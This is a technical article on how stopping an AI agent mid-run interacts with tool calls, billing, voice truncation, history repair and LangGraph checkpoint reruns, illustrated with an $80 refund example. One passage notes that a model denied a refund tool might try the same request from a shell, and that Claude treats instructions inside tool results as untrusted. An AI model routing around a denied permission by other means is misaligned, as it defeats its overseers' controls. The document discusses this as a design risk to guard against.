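The empty field is a problem for companies that charge their own users by the token. In *Cancelling Stream Does Not Show Usage*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Joao_Abrantes described a test that had GPT-5 mini summarize a PDF in background mode with streaming on, then cancelled after 20 pieces of text. Neither the reply to the cancellation nor a later lookup gave any usage. Someone in the thread explained that the usage figures come with a stream's final event, which a cancelled stream never sends, and that OpenAI still records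 the usage for billing. A fix was later announced in the thread, but Joao_Abrantes reran the test and still got no usage figures.

A developer can estimate the cost by counting the tokens in the text received. That count will be too low for a model that reasons before it answers, because OpenAI also counts reasoning tokens as output. The account's billing records are a better guide, although they may not show each response's cost separately.

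It is less clear what customers pay after closing a synchronous connection. A user in the forum thread *What's the timing OPENAI charged?* wrote that OpenAI charges for a streamed response up to the disconnection, plus usually 7–15 tokens, but charges for all of a non-streamed response. A user in *Cancel the OpenAI API request without deducting the cost from the balance* gave a similar account, saying that a non-streamed response runs to the end even after the connection closes. Neither post includes measurements, and the second user said they hadn't checked recently. OpenAI's instruction to close the connection doesn't distinguish between streamed and non-streamed responses.

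Joao_Abrantes's second test also found that no event announced the cancellation. The stream sent the events that normally mark a piece of text and its message as done, and then ended. This could be dangerous if OpenAI also marks half-written tool calls as done, because some harnesses run a function as soon as its call is marked that way, as does OpenAI's own sample code for WebSocket connections. The test covered only text, so it doesn't show whether this happens. As with vLLM, a harness can avoid the risk by ignoring calls that arrive after it asks to cancel.

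### "Cancelled", then "completed"

*Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API* (Jha, 2025), a July post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a cancelled response that later completed on Azure, the Microsoft cloud service that also offers OpenAI's models. Jha sent GPT-4.1 a complex prompt in background mode, without streaming, expecting it to use 10,000–20,000 tokens, and cancelled within a second. A status check returned `cancelled`, but a few minutes later the same check returned `completed`, along with the full response.

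Amira Bedhiafi, a volunteer moderator, answered the next day that this was a known limitation. Bedhiafi described cancellation as "best effort" and wrote that a job may run to completion if a worker has already picked it up. According to Bedhiafi, OpenAI's own service behaves similarly. The answer cites no documentation. Nobody from Microsoft or OpenAI replied in the thread, and it contains no news of a fix.

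Bedhiafi's answer explains why the model might keep working, but not why the status changed. According to OpenAI's documentation, a response has reached its final state once it is no longer `queued` or `in_progress`. One part of the service may have recorded the cancellation while another kept generating and overwrote the record when it finished. If so, the service could have prevented the change by refusing to overwrite a cancelled response. Joao_Abrantes did see responses stay `cancelled`, but was using OpenAI's own service and checked the status right after cancelling, not minutes later.

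A program that checks the status until it becomes final would stop at `cancelled` and miss the change. It is more likely to find the completed response when it looks up old responses, for example after a restart. Bedhiafi recommended that clients keep their own list of cancelled responses and discard any output that arrives for them later.

That is enough if the refund tool is a function in the shop's own code, because no money moves unless the harness runs it. But the Responses API also lets OpenAI's servers call outside services through MCP, a standard for linking models to tools. If the shop had connected its payment company this way, a response that continued after "cancelled" could have sent the refund. Discarding the output would then destroy the shop's evidence that the customer had received $80.

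### The Assistants API

When a developer cancelled a run in OpenAI's older Assistants API, its status changed to `cancelling`, and then to `cancelled` once the cancellation succeeded. OpenAI's *Assistants API deep dive* warned that cancellation was "attempted but not guaranteed". The Responses API has no status for a cancellation in progress. If it did, Jha might have known that the model could still be working.

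When the model called a function in the developer's code, the run's status became `requires_action` until the harness submitted the output. OpenAI described cancelling only for `in_progress` runs. A run expired if it was still waiting about ten minutes after it was created. If the shop's harness had already sent the refund by then, it could no longer submit the confirmation to that run.

An unfinished run could also prevent anyone from adding new messages to its thread. In the forum discussion *Detecting and Managing Bad Runs*, a developer described this happening after a failed tool call. The developer asked whether an app should look for leftover runs whenever it restarts and cancel them, including those waiting for tool outputs.

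Cancelling could also damage the conversation record. A user in *Cancel request in responses api* wrote a script that cancelled any run lasting longer than 40 seconds and started another. The user reported that cancelling deleted the user's message but the assistant finished its answer anyway, so in later runs the thread contained answers without the questions that prompted them. This is only one user's account. The damage it describes is the reverse of an unanswered tool call, which leaves a request in the record without a result.

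The Assistants API no longer exists. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* set its shutdown for August 26, 2026, and after that date developers in *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* reported that their requests returned 404 (not found) errors.

### Steering and hosted agents

OpenAI also lets users redirect a response without cancelling it. With GPT-6 models, a client can send a new message while the response is in progress if it uses a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so both sides can send messages at any time. According to OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, the server first finishes the current item and any of its own tool calls that are already running. If the message interrupts the response, the response ends as `incomplete`, with the reason `steered`, and a new one starts automatically.

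As with GitHub's steering, the message can come too late to stop a function call. If the user types "don't refund it" just after the model finishes writing the refund call, the server can't pass the message to the model until the harness returns a result for the call. Normally, the harness issues the refund to get that result. The harness can prevent this by checking for new user messages first and, as OpenClaw does, returning a substitute result for the skipped call.

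A steering message can also disappear when the connection drops, because the server stores pending messages only for the current connection. OpenAI advises developers to record each message they send and check it against the conversation history before resending it.

OpenAI does more of the work in the newer Agents API. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API*, it runs the Codex harness and sends tool calls to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment. A developer can send a cancel event that ends the agent's current work but keeps the session, so the user can continue the conversation later. Deleting a session that the application no longer needs is a separate step.

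To confirm a cancellation, the developer should look for an event named `agent.session.turn.cancelled`. An idle session isn't sufficient confirmation, because a session can also become idle after succeeding or failing. Unlike the stream for a background response, the session's event stream doesn't replay events that the client missed. OpenAI says a client that was disconnected has to retrieve the session and its saved messages and tool calls. OpenAI doesn't specify in its instructions whether cancelling stops a command already running in the sandbox.

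### Cancelling a group of agents

In an OpenAI beta feature, a model can create subagents that work in parallel within a single response. If three subagents are reviewing a program and one starts searching through irrelevant files, the developer can't cancel only that one. The beta version of *Cancel a response* takes the identifier of the whole response and has no setting for choosing an agent. This version also works only on background responses.

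The main agent can stop a single subagent with the `interrupt_agent` action, which ends the subagent's current turn but keeps its context. According to OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, OpenAI's servers run this action when the model requests it, and the application shouldn't try to run it. A user who wants to stop one subagent therefore has to ask the main agent, much as Summer Yue had to ask OpenClaw.

Cancelling the whole response may not end the run either. Over an ordinary web connection, a response ends once every agent has finished or paused to wait for a function in the developer's code. If the user presses Stop while those functions are running, there is no response to cancel, so the harness has to stop the functions itself and not send the next request.

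OpenAI recommends a WebSocket for groups of agents that make many tool calls. The harness can use it to return each result while the other agents keep working. OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* has no background option, so the cancel endpoint doesn't cover these responses. Closing the connection affects everything on it, which can include up to 16 active responses.

A tool result may also arrive after its response has completed. The server then rejects the result and returns it to the harness, and OpenAI's sample code sends it again in a new request. A harness that uses this code should check whether the user has stopped the run before resending the result, because the new request would start the model again.

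### Interrupting a voice

In a spoken conversation, stopping the model also requires correcting the record of what the user heard. In OpenAI's Realtime API, which is for models that listen and speak, the server by default cancels the model's response and starts a new one when it detects the user's speech. By then, the server may have generated much more than the user has heard, because it produces audio faster than the audio plays, according to Microsoft's *Realtime audio reference*.

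Suppose the shop's agent generates ten seconds of speech: "I can refund the $80 to your card today. That will also end the warranty on your headphones. Shall I go ahead?" The first sentence takes four seconds to play. The customer then interrupts with "Yes, please" before hearing about the warranty.

| Stage | Agent's message in the server's record | What the customer has heard |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the interruption | 10 seconds of audio | 4 seconds |
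| After cancelling the response | 10 seconds of audio | 4 seconds |
| After truncating the message at 4,000 milliseconds | 4 seconds of audio | 4 seconds |

Cancelling changes nothing here, because the server has already generated the whole message. If the record stays as it is, the model may take "Yes, please" as agreement to lose the warranty. *Truncating* the message removes the six seconds that the customer never heard, so the model can mention the warranty again before it requests the refund.

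Who does the truncating depends on the type of connection. With WebRTC, a technology for live audio and video, or SIP, which telephone systems use, OpenAI's server keeps track of how much audio has played and truncates the message automatically. With a WebSocket, as OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* explains, the client has to do it:

1. The client receives an event showing that the user has started speaking.
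2. It stops playback and notes how much of the message it has played. At 24,000 samples per second, 96,000 samples make four seconds.
3. It sends a `conversation.item.truncate` event with the message's identifier and `audio_end_ms` set to 4000.

The client has to count only the audio it has played. In this example it may have received all ten seconds, and sending 10000 would leave the warning about the warranty in the record.

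The written transcript is harder to correct. OpenAI says the model can't match its transcript precisely to the audio. Truncating removes the text for the part that didn't play, but doesn't produce an accurate transcript of the part that did. Microsoft says truncating deletes the server's transcript, so that the conversation contains no text the user doesn't know about. A developer in *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript* complained of not getting a transcript of roughly what the user heard. A shop that needs written proof of what it told a customer should therefore keep the audio and a record of when playback stopped.

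Automatic detection can also stop the agent when nobody meant to interrupt it, for example if the server classifies a cough as speech. Developers can turn off automatic interruption, or have the user hold down a button to talk. When the user presses the button, the app cancels any response in progress and removes the audio that hasn't played.

As with an abort in vLLM, cancelling the speech doesn't stop a refund request that the app has already sent.

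## Claude and coding agents: tool calls left without a result

After a stop, a harness can leave a half-finished sentence in the conversation and carry on, but some model providers reject any conversation that contains an unanswered tool call. Anthropic does this in the Claude API, which coding agents and other harnesses use to send conversations to Claude models. Before continuing, the harness has to delete the call or write a result for it, and after a badly timed stop it may have no record of the actual result.

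### The pairing rule

A conversation in the Claude API is a list of messages. Each message has the role `user` or `assistant` and is made up of blocks. A tool call is a `tool_use` block in an assistant message. Its result is a `tool_result` block with the same ID, which goes in a user message because the API has no separate role for tools.

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* requires tool results to come in the next message after the calls, before any text in that message. Suppose the user stops the shop's agent at 3.6 seconds in the refund timeline, after the harness has sent the request, and then types a question about the refund.

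| Message | History that breaks the rule | Valid history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (`user`) | Text asking for an $80 refund and an email to the customer | The same |
| 2 (`assistant`) | Text, then a `tool_use` block: ID `toolu_01`, name `refund`, amount 80 | The same |
| 3 (`user`) | Text asking whether the refund went through | A `tool_result` block for `toolu_01`, then the same text |

The API rejects the first history as an invalid request, with the error "tool_use ids were found without tool_result blocks immediately after". Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* lists text placed before the result as a second cause of this error, so a harness that writes a result but puts the user's question in front of it will also fail.

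The API doesn't check whether a result is true, and even an empty one satisfies the rule. The harness can flag a result as an error, but the flag is either true or false, so it can't mark a call whose outcome is still unknown.

### Electric: the same error on every wake

In Electric, a system that stores each agent run as a timeline, one crash could disable an agent permanently. The developer alco (2026), in *Fix pending tool result causing Anthropic API contract violation on runtime restart*, describes how this happened:

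1. The harness saved a tool call to the timeline with a status such as `executing`.
2. The desktop app crashed while the tool was running, so the harness never saved a result and the status never changed.
3. When the agent next woke up, the harness rebuilt the message history from the timeline. It included the call, but it added results only for calls marked `completed` or `failed`.
4. The API rejected the history. This changed nothing in the timeline, so the harness sent the same broken history on every later wake and got the same error.

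The user couldn't fix this by typing a new message, because the unanswered call was still there earlier in the history.

One of the project's tests required the behavior that caused the loop. It checked that a pending call appeared in the history without a result. That is reasonable while a tool is still running, but after a crash, a call still marked pending will never get a result. When alco changed the code to add a result, this test failed and the other 689 passed. The change was still open a week later.

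Retrying can also break the history. altendky (2026) described a bug in OpenCode, another coding agent. When a stream failed before the harness had marked the end of a step, the harness retried and appended the new output to the same stored message. The merged message had text and tool calls interleaved, and the API rejected it.

### Calls cut off while the model is writing them

At 2.5 seconds in the refund timeline, the model has written only part of the refund call. According to Anthropic's *Streaming messages*, the stream opens each call with an event containing its ID, the tool's name and empty arguments. A harness that saves the call when it opens can therefore end up with a refund call with no amount. OpenCode's records contained calls like this. According to altendky, the harness left the unfinished call pending and later closed it with the text "Tool execution aborted" and empty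 arguments.

If a tool call's arguments don't parse, Anthropic recommends returning an error result that contains the broken text under the key `INVALID_JSON`. This preserves the text for debugging and shows Claude why the tool didn't run. The error result works well when the user still wants the action. After a deliberate stop, the harness should add that the user stopped the call, because Claude typically corrects and retries an invalid call two or three times.

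A user of an agent on Cloudflare's platform lost their connection during a long app-building task, and the saved response ended with a tool call whose arguments were half-written. The recovery software tried seven times in about 88 seconds to continue the response but got no new tokens, because the model cannot continue from a half-written call. The software then stopped trying and prompted the user to send a new message. The user lost that turn's output, although the agent still worked and completed another turn about eight seconds later.

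The proposed fix was to delete the partial call and resume generating from the last complete part of the response. According to Anthropic, how a harness continues from the remaining text depends on the model. With Claude 4.5 and earlier models, the harness places the partial text at the start of Claude's next message. With later models, it sends a user message that contains the partial text and asks Claude to continue.

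Generating again has no side effects to undo, because the tool never ran. But it assumes that the user wants the work to continue. Someone might close a browser tab at 2.5 seconds to prevent the refund, and software that treats this as a lost connection would have the model write the refund call again. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* explains that for such cases in Think, the company's framework for chat agents, the developer's code can return `continue: false`, which keeps the partial response without starting another. Otherwise Think makes up to ten attempts by default, and the count resets whenever an attempt makes progress.

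### Deleting the call

The harness has more options when a call is complete. The simplest is to remove the call from the history so that it no longer needs a result. A proposed change to OpenClaw does this for every assistant message that ended in an abort or an error. OpenClaw had previously left such messages unchanged to avoid inventing results for incomplete calls, but the calls without results then made whole sessions unusable.

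After the harness deletes a tool call, the model sees the text it wrote before the call but nothing about the call itself. The harness has to be careful about what else it removes, because Anthropic warns that the API can reject a request if the harness has altered *thinking blocks*, the parts of assistant messages that hold the model's reasoning.

Deletion is meant to prevent unanswered tool calls, but discarding the wrong item can create one. Google's *Cancel agent runs* explains that the company's Agent Development Kit discards events still in progress when a run is cancelled. If the kit has already delivered the refund call but not its result, discarding the result would leave the call unanswered.

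### Writing a result at the moment of cancellation

If the harness is still running when the stop arrives, it can write the missing result immediately. A test in *agent-sdk 0.9.2*, a toolkit for building agents in Rust, shows this. A simulated model requests a shell command, and the tool starts but waits forever, ignoring the cancellation signal as many real shell commands would. When the test cancels the run, the harness stops waiting and records "Cancelled by user" as the tool's result. It marks this result as a success, although the run ends as cancelled.

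The test then checks that the history contains exactly one result for the call. It starts a second run on the same conversation with an unrelated question and confirms that the new request contains no unanswered call. This is good evidence that the history stays valid, but the test doesn't cover side effects because its tool has none. A real command might keep running after the harness stops waiting for it.

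AgentScope's *Interrupt Agent* describes similar behavior in AgentScope, a Python framework for agents. When a user interrupts a paused agent, the harness writes a result for each pending call and marks it as interrupted by the user. An agent can pause to wait for the user's approval or for an outside program to execute the call. The mark is more reliable in the first case, because the tool hasn't run. In the second, the outside program may already have sent the refund. AgentScope discards the pending state in both cases.

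Jin and colleagues write that in Agentao, the harness that checks each call against a permission policy, the results for denied and cancelled calls include an instruction not to retry the denied action by other means. Without that instruction, a model that can't use the refund tool might try to send the same request from a shell. Agentao also passes the cancellation on to tools that support it. A cancelled call must not look like an ordinary success in the log that the surrounding application reads, so agent-sdk's label would not be acceptable there.

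A harness can also write the missing result too early. *fix(agents): wait for agent idle before flushing pending tool results* describes such a bug in OpenClaw. After an overloaded server caused a retry, the harness treated the agent as finished and filled in "missing tool result" errors while tools were still executing. In one real session, the error came 53 milliseconds after the call. In the refund example, this would put an error in the record while the payment request was on its way. The fix was to wait until the agent was idle before filling in missing results.

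### Writing a result when the history is next loaded

After a crash, the harness is no longer running, so the repair has to wait until the program restarts. In Electric, alco proposed adding an error result for any call without a final status, with the text "Tool execution was interrupted before completion" followed by the last known status.

In an automated review of the change, Claude pointed out that two of that status's three possible values, `started` and `args_complete`, mean the tool never began executing. A refund call marked `args_complete` can't have moved any money, provided the harness saves the change to `executing` before it sends the request. Claude also noted that the repair doesn't update the timeline. The harness therefore has to recreate the same error on each wake, and the call still appears in progress to other parts of the system.

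The Rust toolkit uses a separate message after a crash: "Tool execution was interrupted by a crash. Please retry." The cancellation test in *agent-sdk 0.9.2* checks that this message never appears after a deliberate stop. If it did, this repair message could lead the model to rerun a command the user had stopped.

Cloudflare's Think also repairs the history just before the next request to the model. By default it gives the unanswered call an error result, partly so that the model doesn't silently run the call again. Cloudflare's *Agents SDK adds background sub-agents and a unified turn entry point* (2026) announced the same repair for AIChatAgent, another Cloudflare framework, in June 2026.

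Developers can replace the default text for particular tools. Cloudflare's example is a tool that asks the user a question. The user's next message normally answers it, so an error would be misleading, and the developer can turn the call into ordinary text instead. A developer could use the same function to write specific text for refund calls. But a repaired tool call has to end as available, errored or denied, so as in the Claude API, the developer can only use the text to say that the outcome is unknown.

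### Returning the partial output

A tool stopped partway through may already have produced useful output. *Capture terminal output when thread is interrupted* (Feldman, January 2026) changed the code editor Zed to keep that output. When the user presses Escape or the Stop button, Zed's terminal tool kills the command and returns whatever the command has printed as the result, along with "The user stopped this command". The model can then answer questions about what the command was doing. If the command exceeds its time limit, the result mentions a timeout instead, so the model doesn't mistake a slow command for one that the user rejected.

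Zed has to wait for its tools to respond to a stop so that it can collect their output. This caused a new problem because most tools never checked for a stop, so a file edit or web request could run to the end after the user pressed Escape. Feldman's *Fix cancellation regression* added the check to 15 more tools, including those that edit, move and delete files and those that call outside services through MCP. Each now stops waiting as soon as the user cancels.

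The results for the file-deletion tool and MCP tools are less informative than the terminal's. The deletion tool checks for a stop while it prepares the files, before it has deleted anything, and again while it waits for the deletion to finish. The result is "Delete cancelled by user" in both cases, although the file may already be gone by the second check. For an MCP tool, the harness writes "MCP tool cancelled by user" after it has sent the request to the outside server.

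### What each repair does to the refund

If the stop comes at 3.1 seconds, before the harness has sent the request, all of these repairs are adequate. The customer hasn't received the $80, and nothing in the history implies that they have. At 4.1 seconds, the customer has the $80, but the confirmation hasn't reached the harness.

| Repair | What the model sees about the refund | Problem after a stop at 4.1 seconds |
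|---|---|---|
| Deleting the call | Nothing | The conversation contains no trace of a refund that happened |
| agent-sdk, after a cancellation | "Cancelled by user" | It reads as though the customer wasn't paid |
| agent-sdk, after a crash | An interruption and "Please retry" | The model may refund the order again |
| Electric | An interruption "before completion", with the status `executing` | The status suggests that the request may have gone out, but the refund did complete |
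| AgentScope, paused for outside execution | An interruption by the user | The outcome is missing |
| Agentao | A cancellation and an instruction not to try other means | A second refund is less likely, but the first stays hidden |
| Zed, through MCP | "MCP tool cancelled by user" | It reads as though the customer wasn't paid |

"Cancelled by user" accurately describes the run, but the history shows it as the result of the refund call. A model that takes it literally will conclude that no refund was made and, if asked, may confidently tell the user so even if the refund went through. If the user later decides to make the refund after all, the model has no reason to check for an earlier one and may pay the customer twice.

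Deleting the call carries the same risk and also removes the first attempt from the conversation. Deletion is the right repair for a partial call, which can't have had any effect. But if the harness may have executed the call, deletion removes the ID, amount and order number that someone would need to find the payment.

Partial output sometimes helps. If the refund tool is a script that prints a line before it contacts the payment company, the result in Zed would include that line, which would show that the request might have been sent. A tool that makes a single web request and prints nothing while it waits has no partial output to return.

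### Recording the outcome as unknown

Payment companies already tell developers how to handle a missing reply. Stripe's *error handling* covers the case where the connection between the developer's server and Stripe fails during a request. Developers shouldn't assume that the request succeeded or that it failed. They can check the status of the relevant payment object or wait for a *webhook*, a notification that Stripe sends to their server when an operation succeeds or fails.

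The outcome of a tool call can be unknown even when the server replies. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises developers to treat a 500 response, which signals a server error, as indeterminate because the operation may still have had side effects. It also advises them not to retry with a new idempotency key until they know what happened to the original request. A harness that creates a new key for every tool call would break this rule whenever a model retried a refund without knowing whether the first one went through.

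A stop at 3.6 or 4.1 seconds puts the harness in the same position as a failed connection. It can handle the refund as follows:

1. It records the call as sent with an unknown outcome, and keeps the order number, the amount and the key.
2. It asks the payment company for the status of the refund.
3. If the company confirms the refund or its failure, the harness writes that as the tool result.
4. If the company has no record of a refund, the harness keeps the outcome as unknown for as long as the original request could still take effect.
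5. Once the outcome is known, the harness reports it. It retries a failed refund only if the user still wants one.

The pairing rule leaves time to look up what happened, because the API checks the history only when the harness sends the next request. Until then, a call can stay in the harness's records without a result. Suppose the user presses Stop at 3.6 seconds, the refund goes through at 3.9 seconds, and the user types a new message at 20 seconds. If the harness looks up the refund at 5 seconds, it can write an accurate result well before Claude sees the conversation again.

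A lookup is a new request, though, and Joshi's central rule for a harness is that no new tool or request starts after a stop. A developer who wants to follow that rule strictly can wait for the user's next message before looking up the refund. In the meantime, the interface should display a notice such as "Stopped. An $80 refund may have gone through" rather than just "Cancelled", so that the user has a reason to check.

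If the outcome is still unknown when the conversation continues, the result has to convey this in words, for example: "The harness sent this refund request. The user stopped the run before a reply arrived, so the refund may have gone through." Flagging the result as an error is reasonable, since the call didn't return normally, but the flag alone isn't enough. A model could easily take it to mean that the refund failed and should be retried.

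It is less obvious where to put an instruction such as "check the refund's status before trying again". Anthropic encourages developers to write error results that include what Claude should try next. But it also says that Claude's training leads it to treat instructions inside tool results as potentially untrusted, because tool results often contain text from third parties. It advises developers to put only data in the result and their own instructions in a user message after it. On Claude Opus 4.8 and later models, they can use a mid-conversation system message instead. Agentao puts its instruction not to retry inside the result, so Claude may give it less weight than Agentao's designers intended.

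The real outcome may arrive after the harness has written "unknown" as the result, for example through a webhook ten minutes later. Each call takes exactly one result, so the harness can't add a second. It could replace the first, but then the inference server couldn't reuse its cache from that point on. Adding the outcome to the next user message keeps the cache usable and preserves a record of the information the model had at the time.

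### When only some of the calls have finished

Claude often requests several tools in one turn, and each call can be at a different stage when the run stops. Suppose the shop's agent asks to save a note on the order, refund the $80 and email the customer. When the user presses Stop, the note is saved, the refund request has been sent but has no result yet, and the email tool hasn't started.

| Call | What the harness knows | Result to write |
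|---|---|---|
| Save the note | It finished | The tool's real output |
| Refund $80 | The harness sent the request and got no reply | Sent, outcome unknown |
| Email the customer | The tool never started | Not executed, because the user stopped the run |

Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* requires one result for every call, all in the next user message. If the harness returned only the result for the note, the API would reject the request. For a call that the harness decides not to run, the page still requires a result, flagged as an error, with a brief explanation such as "Not executed" and the reason. Sending the results in separate messages is also a mistake, because Claude then learns from the conversation to stop making parallel calls.

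Some harnesses write the same text for every unfinished call. AgentScope's repair marks every pending call as interrupted by the user, and Sema Code's placeholder marks every one as cancelled. If the user later asks the agent to finish the job, it can safely send the email but needs to check the refund first, and the model can't tell from identical results which call needs checking.

The order in which the harness runs the calls determines how many outcomes can be unknown after a stop. Anthropic lets developers choose the order for most tools, and suggests that tools with side effects may be better run one at a time. For its computer and browser tools, it requires the harness to run the calls in sequence and stop at the first failure.

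Suppose the model requests five refunds in one turn, and each takes 1.2 seconds from request to confirmation, as in the refund timeline. Running them in parallel takes 1.2 seconds in total, but a stop during that time can leave the outcomes of all five unknown. If the harness runs them one at a time, they take 6 seconds, but a stop leaves at most one outcome unknown. The harness can accurately report the others as finished or never started, so the user has at most one payment to look up.

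## LangGraph: pausing, resuming and cancelling from checkpoints

LangGraph, an open-source framework for building agents, saves the state of the whole run as it proceeds, including more than the conversation. An agent can therefore pause for a person's decision and continue months later on a different machine. When the agent continues, LangGraph runs some of its code again, so if that code sends a refund, the customer may receive the money twice.

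### Steps, threads and checkpoints

With LangGraph, a developer builds an agent from *nodes*. Each node is an ordinary function that might call the model, run a tool or ask a person a question. The nodes share a *state*, which usually includes the messages so far. LangGraph runs them in rounds known as *super-steps*, and Campos (2025), in *Building LangGraph*, describes what happens in each one:

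1. LangGraph selects the nodes whose inputs have changed since they last ran.
2. It runs those nodes in parallel, giving each its own copy of the state.
3. Once they have all finished, it applies their updates to the shared state in a fixed order, so the result doesn't depend on which node finished first.

LangGraph then saves the new state as a checkpoint. A *thread* is the series of checkpoints for one conversation or task, and a program loads it by its ID. In an example from LangChain, the company that develops LangGraph, running a graph with two nodes, one after the other, produces four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node. Every checkpoint contains the state and the names of the nodes to run next, but not how far a node had got.

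When several nodes run in parallel, LangGraph also saves each one's output as soon as it finishes. If one node fails, resuming the run doesn't repeat the ones that succeeded.

When a program loads a thread and supplies new input, LangGraph starts new work from the saved state. If the program supplies no input, LangGraph continues any unfinished work. If it supplies the ID of an older checkpoint, LangGraph *replays* the run from there. It skips the nodes before the checkpoint and reruns those after it, including their model calls and requests to outside services. A developer who replays a run to find out why the email went wrong could therefore refund the customer a second time.

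### Pausing with `interrupt()`

A node pauses the run by calling a function named `interrupt()`. LangChain describes the sequence:

1. The node calls `interrupt()` with a question or other data for the person.
2. The call raises an exception, which ends the node's function early. LangGraph catches the exception and saves the state.
3. The program that started the run receives the question. The thread then waits for as long as the person needs.
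4. The program invokes the graph again with the same thread ID and the person's answer.
5. LangGraph starts the node again from its first line. This time `interrupt()` returns the answer, and the function continues.

Suppose the shop's developer writes a node that sends the refund and then asks a manager whether to email the customer. In simplified code:

```python
def refund_node(state):
    refund(order=1042, amount=80)
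    send = interrupt("Refund sent. Email the customer?")
    if send:
        email_customer(order=1042)

graph.invoke(task, thread)                  # pays $80, then pauses
graph.invoke(Command(resume=True), thread)  # pays $80 again, then emails
```

The customer receives $160, unless the payment company refuses the second refund. This happens even if the manager answers no, because the refund line runs again before `interrupt()` returns the answer. A second question in the same node would need another resume and cause a third refund. In general, code before the first of *k* pauses in a node runs *k* + 1 times.

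LangGraph can also give an answer to the wrong question, because it matches answers to questions by position. Suppose a node asks a manager to approve a refund, unless the purchase has already been refunded, and then asks whether to close the customer's account. The manager says yes to the refund and no to closing the account. When the node restarts after the second answer, the purchase has already been refunded, so the code skips the first question. The account question is now first and receives the first answer, which was yes.

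A general error handler around `interrupt()` catches the exception that was supposed to pause the run. The run then continues, and a refund further down the function may go out without anyone's approval. The type of the answer also matters, because Python treats the text "no" as true in a simple `if` test. Since version 1.2.12, developers can specify the type of answer they expect, and LangGraph can check it.

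Code that doesn't change anything outside the conversation can still produce wrong results when it runs twice. *LangGraph HITL*, by a developer called anton, describes a betting agent whose node fetched simulated statistics, recommended a player and paused for approval. The statistics favored Messi by 4 to 2, and the user approved a bet on him. When the node ran again, new statistics favored Ronaldo by 5 to 1, so the agent recorded an approved bet on Ronaldo. Similarly, a refund node that converts currencies before the pause could pay a different amount from the one approved.

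### Why LangGraph runs the node again

Campos argues that an agent written as one long function can't support this kind of pause. Some programming languages can suspend a function, but they can't save the suspended function in a form that another machine could load. LangGraph can save the state between nodes, so a resumed run starts at the beginning of a node.

Campos says that leaving the program running until the person answers doesn't work when many agents are waiting at once or when an answer takes days or months. LangGraph's developers considered existing systems for long-running programs, such as Temporal, but found that these added delays between steps and slowed down as a run's history grew. LangGraph loads only the latest checkpoint, so it can resume a long run without repeating the earlier steps.

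LangChain's *Making it easier to build human-in-the-loop agents with interrupt* (2024) announced `interrupt()`. The post compares it to Python's `input()`, which waits for someone to type an answer, and mentions that `interrupt()` reruns earlier work in the node. The similarity makes the function easy to learn, but it may also explain why developers overlook the rerun, since code before `input()` runs only once.

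These are good reasons for not resuming in the middle of a function, but they don't explain why LangGraph offers no supported way for a node to check whether it is running for the second time. Anthony, a user of LangChain's forum, asked for one in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*. Anthony's team was getting duplicate log entries, and some of its nodes had to do their work exactly once per pause so that a person could verify it. Anthony had found an internal flag that shows when a node is resuming, but it also turns on when LangGraph retries a failed node.

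Another user replied that the flag wasn't safe to rely on and that running the node again was "the contract". This user suggested splitting the node in two, or having the node write a marker into the state and check for it on the second run. But LangGraph normally saves a node's updates to the state only when the node finishes, and `interrupt()` stops the node before then, so the marker would have to be in an outside database or come from an earlier node. Anthony's team decided to split its nodes, although Anthony had called this "ceremony forced by the runtime".

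Other users have asked for changes to LangGraph itself. *Native Mid-Node State Persistence Support (Checkpointing During Node Execution)* requests a way to save progress partway through a node, because splitting a node can be unnatural or make the graph more complicated. In *Feature Request*, alonahmias wanted to avoid computing the question for `interrupt()` twice. A proposed change didn't help because the pause was in a *subgraph*, a smaller graph that runs inside a node of a larger one, and the compute-heavy node still ran again.

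Subgraphs make repeated execution harder to spot. When a subgraph resumes, LangGraph restarts both the node that paused and the node in the parent graph that called the subgraph. If the calling node issues a refund, the refund can therefore repeat even if `interrupt()` is called in a different file.

### Preventing a second refund after a pause

The simplest solution is to put the refund after `interrupt()`, so the node doesn't reach it until the person has answered. This works well for approvals, where the question comes before the payment. LangChain also recommends rechecking prices, stock and other outside information after a long pause. For example, a colleague might refund the order by hand while the shop's agent waits.

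If the refund has to come before the question about the email, the developer can put the refund in its own node and the question in the next. LangGraph has finished the refund node by the time the second node pauses, so resuming doesn't run the refund again.

A developer who wants to keep everything in one node can make the refund a *task*, a function whose result LangGraph saves separately. When the node restarts and reaches the task, LangGraph supplies the saved result instead of calling the function. LangChain's *Durable execution* recommends a separate task for each operation with side effects, because LangGraph skips only the work whose result it has saved.

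Tasks have not always worked after deployment. When anton moved the statistics into a task, the betting agent behaved correctly on a local machine. On LangChain's server, the task ran again after the pause, without an error message. anton traced this to the code that looks up saved results, which worked only if the developer supplied checkpoint storage when building the graph. The server rejected graphs that did this and added its own storage later. It isn't clear whether LangChain has fixed this. LangChain still allows tasks inside nodes, so developers should test them on the server they plan to use. anton's test is to print a message before the pause, resume the run and see whether the message appears twice.

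Sometimes an outside system handles both the approval and the payment. LangChain advises submitting the payment job in one node and pausing in another, so that the job's ID is saved in a checkpoint before the pause. When someone resumes the run, the agent should look up the job's status, because that person may not have approved the payment.

### What a crash loses or repeats

A planned pause stops a node at a known line, but a crash can stop it anywhere. How much work LangGraph must repeat after a crash depends partly on which of three *durability modes* it uses. The mode controls when LangGraph saves checkpoints. For example, the shop's agent might refund the order in one node and then crash in the email node.

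| Mode | When LangGraph saves | What runs again after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| `exit` | When the run finishes, fails with an error or pauses | Everything, including the refund |
| `async` | While the next super-step is running | The email node, and also the refund if LangGraph hadn't finished saving |
| `sync` | Before the next super-step starts | The email node |

The `exit` mode is the fastest for long runs and `sync` is the slowest. For an agent that moves money, the extra time is probably worth it, because `sync` prevents a crash in one node from repeating an earlier node's effects.

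But even `sync` can't prevent a repeated refund request if the crash happens inside the refund node. At 4.1 seconds in the refund timeline, the customer has the $80, but the node is still waiting for confirmation, so LangGraph has no result to save. If the process crashes then, the node starts again when the run resumes and sends a second request. A task has the same weakness, because LangGraph may rerun one that started but didn't finish.

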